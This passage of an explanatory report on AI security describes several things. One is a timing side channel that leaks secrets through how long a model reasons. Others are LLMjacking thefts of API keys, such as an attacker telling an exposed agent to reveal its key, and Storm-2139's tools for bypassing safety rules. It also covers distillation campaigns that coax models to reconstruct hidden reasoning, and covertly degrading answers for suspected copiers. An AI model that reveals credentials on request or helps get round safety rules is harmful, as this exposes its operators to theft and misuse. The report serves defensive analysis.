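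Better encryption also does not close the side channel that Green found. He gave a model a secret and got it to reason for longer when a chosen bit of the secret was 1 than when it was 0. The visible answer was the same either way, but the size of the encrypted block and the delay before the answer both revealed the bit. A chat app user could measure that delay without seeing the block.

Panfilov and colleagues question whether providers should hide reasoning, because customers then have to trust the summaries. When Opus 4.8 solved a competition problem, the summary described a step-by-step solution, but the decoded reasoning began by recognising the problem and stating the answer. The team suggests providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so many more people could check how those models work.

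## Case reports: stolen keys and unauthorised use

Stealing a model or its hidden reasoning takes skill, but anyone who gets a customer's API key can use the model immediately at the customer's expense. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

### How a service knows who is calling

The provider's server bills each request to the account whose API key was sent with it. The server usually accepts the key from any computer, so a stolen key works until the customer cancels it.

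A token that expires limits the damage if it is stolen. The customer's program first proves its identity, for example by logging in, and receives a token that works for perhaps an hour. Cloud companies use both permanent keys and temporary tokens. A business may give a program a permanent key that can request temporary tokens, and the same key may also open databases and storage.

Thieves can steal tokens too. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), one group set up a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting data that contained an active token. The token let the attackers in without a password or a second login step.

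### Keys in apps and public code

A developer can add a chatbot to an app by putting the provider's API key in the app's code, so that each phone calls the provider directly. Anyone who installs the app can then search its code for the key. Hiding the key better doesn't help much, because the app has to send it with every request and the phone's owner can inspect the phone's traffic.

*LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 11 exposed their credentials for the model provider. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) found 132 apps that used another company's model through an API, 87 of which called it directly. A direct call requires a key on the phone, but some apps may ask users to supply their own keys, so 87 is not a count of leaked keys.

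Keys also leak through public code. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI had left a key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For two months, anyone who found it could have used private models that xAI had apparently built to work with internal data from Musk's companies. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a physician building a medical app describes how an AI coding agent put a Gemini key into code that users' browsers download. Someone copied the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges.

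The usual solution is to put the developer's own server between the app and the model. The app sends the user's question to this server, which checks the user's account, adds the provider's key and passes the request on, so the key never reaches the phone. If someone misuses the service, the developer can block that user, whereas cancelling a key shared by every copy of the app would cut off everybody.

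The server itself has to check that users stay within an app's limits. In *LM-Scout*, 68 apps limited the length of a question. The researchers got round the limit in the 63 apps that enforced it only in the text box, but not in the five that checked it on the server. They also avoided the payment limits in 95 of 115 apps. Some servers gave every new guest a token for free questions, so the researchers kept asking for new tokens.

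An automated version of the study, run on 2,950 apps, produced a working script for unrestricted use of the model in 120 cases. The number of vulnerable apps may be higher, since an app the tool failed to break into could still be vulnerable.

### Stolen cloud accounts

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) introduced the term in its title. Brucato works for Sysdig, which sells cloud security software. The attackers he describes broke into a system running vulnerable web software, copied its cloud credentials and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the owner's account. Their tools could test credentials for ten AI services. In some tests, they sent a deliberately invalid request and used the error message to check whether the account had access to a model, which avoided running it.

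Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that lets many people send requests through stolen accounts without seeing the keys. This suggested that the attackers meant to sell access.

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that attackers had begun enabling models that the victims had never used and turning off prompt logging. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July. About 95% of the prompts it analysed were role-playing conversations, mostly with adult content. But Sysdig could read only the prompts of attackers who hadn't checked whether the account was logging them, and more careful attackers may have had other purposes.

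Some thieves don't need a key because they find AI servers that their owners have left open without a password. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a campaign in which attackers searched for such servers and resold access at discounts of 40–60%. They recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy servers in December 2025 and January 2026. The count covers attempts on decoys, not victims, and the researchers' employer, Pillar Security, sells protection against such attacks.

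### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, according to Security Affairs. Microsoft alleges that the group, which it calls Storm-2139, used customers' credentials collected from public sources to get into AI services, then sold access along with tools for bypassing the services' safety rules. Users made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

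Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, and users. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, it announced that it had amended its complaint in February 2025 to name the main developers. The complaint gives only Microsoft's account, but its claims are specific and the defendants can contest them in court. The case also suggests that people may steal keys to avoid being identified as well as to save money, because the AI provider's records link the harmful requests to the victim's account.

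### A theft described by its victim

The best-documented theft of 2026 was from METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, behind a web page that required a Google login. The page's software, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login check and left the page open to the internet for several days.

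According to METR (2026), an attacker found the page, told an agent to reveal its API key, and added a separate login to the server so they could return. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its normal tests use huge numbers of tokens and often produce spurious error messages. Its internal dashboard did not show every user when requests had hit the provider's limits. It wasn't paying for the credits, so no budget ran out, and it had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

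METR sells no security product, its account of the theft is unflattering to itself, and an outside consultant checked its findings. The stolen key worked only with public models. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without the usual safeguards, and losing one of those could have done far more harm than a large bill.

### What the thefts cost

Brucato's widely repeated figure of $46,000 a day is a calculation, not a bill. He assumed that a thief would use Claude 2 through Amazon's cloud at the maximum rate of 500,000 tokens a minute. At an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, that costs $8 a minute. Doing this in four of Amazon's regions around the clock would cost

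$8 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

Sysdig later raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for a more expensive model, Claude 3 Opus. Sysdig sells detection software, so it has a reason to publish the worst case, but losses reported since then have been of a similar size or larger.

| Case | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brucato, May 2024 | $46,080 a day | worst-case calculation |
| Sysdig, September 2024 | over $100,000 a day | estimate for a dearer model |
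| Software firm in Mexico, February 2026 | $82,314 in 48 hours | bill, as reported by the victim |
| METR, March 2026 | about $600,000 in three weeks | value of free credits |
| Mandiant's clients, 2026 | over $100,000 in a day, up to $1 million in total | investigators' figures |

The Mexican firm had three developers and normally spent $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Google replied that customers are responsible for protecting their own keys, Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The developers deny making any obvious mistake.

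The last row comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant. Its cases are probably larger than average, because few companies hire investigators over a small bill. In one, an attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars, or about $2 per call. Help Net Security reports that the keys supplied Jet Night, a service offering unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month.

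### How app attestation works

A developer whose server stands between the app and the model still needs to know whether a request comes from the real app or from a thief's script. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity are meant to answer this. App Attest works as follows:

1. The app asks the iPhone to create a pair of keys. The private key stays in an isolated part of the chip and never leaves it.
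2. The developer's server sends a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
3. Apple checks the device and signs a statement that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device running this particular app. The statement is tied to the challenge, as in server attestation.
4. The server checks Apple's signature, the challenge and the app's identity, then stores the public key.
5. The app signs later requests with the private key. Each signature includes a counter that must keep rising, which lets the server reject a copied request.

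With Play Integrity, the app sends Google a challenge or a hash of its request. Google returns a signed and encrypted verdict on whether the app is the version distributed through Google Play and whether the phone is a certified Android device. On recent phones, the device check relies partly on a key held in hardware.

In both systems, the developer's server makes the final decision. It might allow 100 questions a day from a phone that passes every check, 10 from a phone that fails the device check, and none from an altered app.

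### What app attestation misses

The owner of a modified phone may be able to start the genuine app, let it pass the checks and then take control of it. App Attest does not report whether someone has broken the iPhone's built-in restrictions. Play Integrity looks for modified systems, but people have repeatedly found ways to hide the changes.

Some people have used attestation keys leaked from other Android devices. Anyone who has such a key can sign false statements about any device, as with the server keys stolen through TEE.fail. Google can revoke a leaked key once it learns of the leak, but many older phones share a key with others of the same model, so revoking it also affects honest owners.

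A thief can also relay other people's questions through an unmodified phone and app. Attestation can't detect this, because everything it checks is genuine, but it makes a per-phone limit harder to evade. If the limit were 100 questions a day, a reseller would need 5,000 phones to relay 500,000 questions a day.

*LM-Scout* offers some evidence of how well checks on the phone resist attack. In 25 apps, code on the phone encrypted the requests or computed a token for each one. For 11 of these, Ibrahim and colleagues wrote scripts that made the running app produce valid tokens, much as DeMistify made apps run their own models. They skipped another 11 apps that checked for tampering or modified phones, because getting past those checks was not trivial. The checks therefore deter some attackers, but the study doesn't show how long they would stop a determined one.

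Strict checks also exclude honest users. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for better security, fails Play Integrity's stricter device checks because Google has not certified it. Phones sold without Google's services can't use Play Integrity at all.

App attestation would not have prevented the thefts from METR or from Mandiant's clients, because the stolen credentials belonged to programs and cloud accounts and no phone was involved.

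### Spending limits, short-lived credentials and monitoring

A hard spending limit would have saved the Mexican firm most of its loss. Its bill grew by about $1,700 an hour on average, so a $500 limit would have stopped the thief after about 18 minutes. An alert only helps if someone reads it in time, and at that rate the bill would have grown by nearly $14,000 if an alert had gone unread for eight hours overnight. Tom's Hardware reports that Google offered some developers limits on the number of requests and others budget alerts, but the firm wanted a spending cap for each API.

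Rate limits work, at least briefly. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a case from May 2026, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service slowed the account down. But another attacker kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to get round such limits, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

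Short-lived credentials help if the thief can't renew them. In the CrowdStrike case, the attacker used a permanent key to obtain temporary credentials with wider permissions. METR's attacker could have returned to the server for a new token whenever the old one expired. So a business also has to restrict what each key can do. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attackers used stolen keys to turn on AI services that had been off. They could not have done this with keys that lacked permission to do so.

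Monitoring works best against thieves who take a lot from each victim. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a proxy that held 55 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and could spread its customers' requests among them. If such a service used $5,500 worth of tokens a day, spread evenly across the keys, each victim would lose only $100, which a large company might not notice. The best evidence that detection hurts the sellers is indirect. Jet Night has announced several outages, and Google's researchers think the likely cause is victims finding the thefts and cancelling their keys.

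### Thefts that go unnoticed

Case reports can't show how often people misuse stolen keys, because victims usually discover a theft through an abnormally large bill. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* quotes Crystal Morin of Sysdig, who warns that victims may never notice misuse that stays at a low volume. Even METR, which had specialist staff, missed $600,000 of misuse for three weeks.

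The reported growth in unauthorised use is hard to interpret. Sysdig saw requests rise tenfold in July 2024, but most of those it counted came in two short bursts. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), a Google analyst says his team saw only a few incidents early in 2026 and a whole criminal ecosystem by November. Average prices for AI accounts on underground forums also more than doubled that year. More buyers would explain the rise, but so would accounts becoming harder to steal.

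## Case reports: copying a model through its own interface

A company can copy a rival model's skill without stealing a key or breaking any encryption, by opening accounts and training its own model on the rival's answers. This method, called distillation, works even on models far too large to extract exactly. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused several Chinese developers of doing it on a huge scale, though nearly all the evidence comes from the accusers.

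### How answers become training data

In distillation, the rival's model is the teacher and the copier's model is the student. For each token in the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token. If training raises p from 0.1 to 0.6, the error falls from 2.30 to 0.51.

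Suppose the prompt asks what 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost £2. A student trained only on the teacher's answer, "£8", can learn to produce that number without learning how to work it out. If the teacher instead writes "12 pens make 4 groups of 3, and 4 × £2 = £8", the student has to predict every step, and the same steps would also work for 15 pens. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillation.

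A student may not need many such transcripts. In discussing the danger of exposing a model's reasoning, Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained an open model on 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training roughly doubled the open model's score on a maths competition. That model was already capable, so the result doesn't mean that a thousand examples are enough to build a leading one.

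Providers now hide their models' reasoning, so copiers ask for a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Such a reconstruction can be good training material even if the model reached the answer some other way.

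The teacher can also grade the student's answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. This method is a form of reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student learns from the teacher's scores but may pick up little of the teacher's wording.

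### Many accounts, few requests from each

In a February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused Alibaba of a much larger campaign that ran from May to July 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
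|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | unknown |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | hundreds | over 3,400 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | unknown |
| These three together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | under 700 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | over 3,500 | about 43,000 |

A programmer who uses Claude every day could easily send 700 prompts in a few months. A limit low enough to stop accounts like these would also stop many honest customers, and a provider that examined accounts one at a time would miss the campaign. The Alibaba accounts were far busier, averaging about 470 exchanges a day each, or one every three minutes around the clock, so limits on single accounts might have caught more of that traffic.

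According to Anthropic, repetition across accounts revealed the February campaigns. In one typical prompt, the sender asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anyone might send that once, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

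Linking the accounts to a particular company takes more evidence. Anthropic says it used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details are specific enough to make the accusation credible, but outsiders can't check them because the post doesn't include the underlying records.

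OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in the same month. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Reports from several companies are better evidence than a report from one, although all three compete with the firms they accuse.

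### Proxy networks and "transfer stations"

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there go through resellers. A reseller runs a proxy that sends customers' requests through the reseller's accounts. These accounts may be spread across Anthropic's API and several cloud companies, and when Anthropic bans one, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

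That network also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes the distillation requests harder to detect and count. If an account sends 1,000 requests and only 300 are for distillation, counting all of them would more than triple the apparent size of the campaign. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the company separated the two.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe the same trade in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory in which they call the proxies "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one route, the copier's software automatically switches to another. Copiers also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which saves them money.

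Some copiers may not need to write their own prompts. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and used the answers as training data. Such requests are hard to spot because real people wrote them. If the allegation is true, the customers' conversations, some containing sensitive information, also went to a company they hadn't chosen. The Tribune reports that in one request, someone linked to China's People's Liberation Army asked for an analysis of surveillance-camera footage.

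### What the September advisory alleges

The three agencies' advisory, published on 8 September 2026, accuses six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. It lists the models each company allegedly copied and the skills each wanted. For example, the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, its latest model.

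The advisory describes the alleged methods in some detail but gives little evidence that these companies used them. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account records, sample prompts or explanation of how the agencies know what they claim. The agencies may be protecting secret sources. They may also have relied on the American AI companies' own reports, in which case the advisory is less independent of those reports than it appears.

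Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. The advisory says that DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the 12 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. Even Claude 3.7, the first model listed, came out in February 2025, a month after R1.

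DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, so the agencies may have combined several versions under two names. That would explain why Claude 3.7 is on the list, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out too late for a campaign that ended in mid-2025. DeepSeek could have copied older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, before it released R1. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that OpenAI was already investigating DeepSeek in early 2025. The errors make the list poor evidence of what went into the original R1, though they don't clear DeepSeek.

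Moonshot's list is odd in a different way because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets people build on them. Training on that model's answers is very different from using false accounts to access a closed model.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. This is a fair criticism if they mean what the American companies spent to develop the teacher models. But buying the answers would have added little, since even 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

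### What a resemblance between models can prove

Outsiders can't see a provider's logs, but they can check whether a suspected student model resembles its teacher. Panfilov and colleagues compared Claude Opus reasoning decoded from encrypted blocks with the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

In one example, Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 worked on the same physics problem, about four photons in a ring of seven cavities. Kimi-K3 was given the first sentence of Opus's reasoning as the start of its own and continued from there. Both models treated the photons as particles that can't share a cavity, then converted the problem into an easier one about a different kind of particle. Both visible answers began with the heading "Setting Up the Problem", followed by almost the same sentence.

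The resemblance looks suspicious, but part of it has an innocent explanation. The conversion is a standard one any physics student might use, and the borrowed first sentence already pointed Kimi-K3 towards it. The matching heading is harder to explain that way, though it is also a common phrase.

To judge a resemblance, investigators need to know how often unrelated models show it. Suppose a suspected student opens its answers the way Claude does on 30 of 100 problems. If models that never trained on Claude's output do so on 25, the match means little, but if they do so on only one, it is strong evidence of a connection. Such models are hard to find because much of the text on the web now comes from AI models, and any recent model may have learned from it.

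Even a strong match wouldn't show how the student got the material. Programmers publish many of their sessions with Claude, so a developer could collect Claude's visible answers without opening an account. A match with hidden reasoning would be stronger evidence, since that reasoning isn't on the web in readable form. But providers used to show some models' reasoning, and a student could have learned the style from those examples. Similarity can therefore support a claim that one model learned from another, but investigators need account records to prove that a company ran thousands of false accounts.

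The opposite mistake is also possible. A student that learned mainly from Claude's grades might not sound like Claude at all.

### How much the copying matters

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). China's embassy rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack" on the progress of the country's AI industry. This general denial doesn't answer the specific claims about accounts and researchers.

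Independent observers mostly accept that the copying happens but disagree with the agencies about its importance. The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A large campaign shows that a company tried hard, but it doesn't show how much the company's model improved. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies but that it was far from the only factor. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude, as reported in February, was quite small and that the effect of such copying was mixed.

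If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield 300 million tokens, while Alibaba's 151 million would yield about 300 billion. Because the scale differs so much, evidence that one company depends on distillation is weak evidence that another does.

In a memo of 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American AI models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals but can sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

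American officials and companies also worry that copying spreads dangerous skills without the original models' safeguards. Anthropic says that Z.AI took cyber skills from American models to develop GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. It also says that a US government centre rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyberattacks, though that rating is not evidence of how much the model learned from American ones.

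Anthropic has a commercial and a policy interest in how much copying has helped Chinese developers. It supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that those developers' rapid progress doesn't prove the limits have failed, because much of that progress depends on copied American models. If copying has helped less than Anthropic believes, that argument is weaker.

Critics also object that the accusers have done much the same. Authors and publishers have sued American AI companies for training on their work without permission, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. American companies have also distilled one another's models. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese actors have distilled.

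The reports about false accounts are as likely to be true as they were before Musk's admission, but the admission weakens the moral argument that training on a rival's answers is theft in itself, rather than a breach of the rival's terms. Those terms are a contract, which is hard to enforce against a company abroad that bought access through a reseller under false names.

The US government has so far mostly shared information and issued warnings. In his memo, Kratsios promised to tell AI companies about attempted campaigns, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign groups accountable, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September, members of Congress were considering penalties for Chinese companies that copy American models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to find out how much distillation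 contributes to the threat before restricting AI models because of it.

### Finding and blocking copiers

The simplest defence is to check who is opening an account. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types copiers had exploited most often. This makes false accounts harder to open, but it doesn't stop a reseller who can recruit real people or buy existing accounts.

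Providers can also look for unusual behaviour. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the advisory's warning signs, which include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately and groups of accounts that act together. None of these proves copying. A hospital that processes records overnight may use a model day and night, and a university course may create 200 similar accounts in one morning.

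Anthropic uses classifiers (programs trained to recognise suspicious requests) and tools that look for coordination between accounts. It also shares technical details with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing helps because copiers spread their requests over several providers, so no single provider sees the full pattern. But honest customers could lose access to several providers if one company wrongly flags them.

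The most contentious defence is to alter the answers. Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggest several ways to make a suspected copier's data less useful:

- Give less detailed reasoning.
- Present correct information through varying lines of reasoning.
- Vary the style of the answers.
- Send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer.

For confirmed copiers, the agencies say that providers can alter the answers themselves, also without notice.

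These measures depend on secrecy, because a copier who knows about them can discard the altered data. But secrecy also makes the harm worse when the provider wrongly suspects a customer. A customer who is secretly given a weaker model still pays for the better one and may rely on the poorer answers, for example when checking a contract or a piece of medical software. Unlike a customer whose request is refused, he would have no easy way to discover the problem and appeal, because ordinary APIs don't offer proof of which model produced an answer.

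The measures also may not fool copiers for long. The advisory says that copiers already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A copier could, for instance, send the same question through ten accounts and discard any answer that differs from the rest. Altering answers is therefore likely to work best against careless copiers, while mistakes harm honest customers. A visible refusal or a request for identification seems a better response when copying is only suspected.

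### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99% reduction

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

Anthropic credits three changes for the reduction in attacks. It restricted where customers can reuse encrypted reasoning, partly through preserved thinking. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, the company also trained classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, had internal and external testers try to bypass them, and fixed the gaps the testers found. Finally, it banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

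The figure comes from Anthropic's own count of the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted on its platform, and no independent auditor has checked it. The count includes only extraction that Anthropic detects, and the new defences give distillers a good reason to look for methods it would miss. For example, if distillers used to take 1 billion tokens a month and Anthropic now counts 50 million, the measured fall is 95%. If they also take 150 million unnoticed by a new method, the true fall is 80%.

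The count also covers only reasoning, and distillers can still train on Claude's final answers or turn to another provider. The claim is plausible for the methods Anthropic blocked, because the published attacks on encrypted reasoning had stopped working by August. But it doesn't show that rival models now learn 90% less from Claude. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will last.

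Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, as reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million legitimate requests a day could still block up to 100,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. This makes it expensive for someone copying the model to try thousands of variations, but legitimate customers may also be charged for requests that were blocked by mistake.

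The company says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from these networks. Giving up that revenue suggests that it takes the problem seriously, and the volume gives some idea of how much usage copiers and resellers were willing to pay for.
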